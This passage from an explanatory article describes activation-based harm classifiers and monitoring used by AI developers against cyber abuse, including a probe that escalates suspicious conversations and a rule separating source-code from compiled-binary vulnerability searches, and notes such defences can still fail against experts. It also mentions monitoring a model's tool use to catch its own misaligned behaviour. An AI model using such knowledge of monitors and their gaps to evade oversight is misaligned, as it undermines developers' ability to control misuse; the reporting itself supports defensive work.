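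OpenAI nevertheless lists the activation classifiers among the changes that made its safeguards against cyber abuse significantly more robust. Both statements can be true, because a defence can become much harder to break and still fail against experts.

### Harm classifiers and anomaly detectors in production

Anthropic has apparently also extended its design to cybersecurity. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens the activations of all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language model. The system lets users search for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks such searches in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

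None of these accounts describes an anomaly detector in production, or a detector that reads expert routing or attention. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its later model GPT-6 Astra, but to catch misaligned behaviour by the model itself.

The rule for Claude Opus 5 suggests one reason developers might prefer trained classifiers. Security researchers routinely examine source code and compiled programs, and neither activity necessarily looks unusual inside the model. A classifier can learn what a developer allows from labelled examples of allowed and prohibited requests, which a detector fitted only to ordinary traffic doesn't have.
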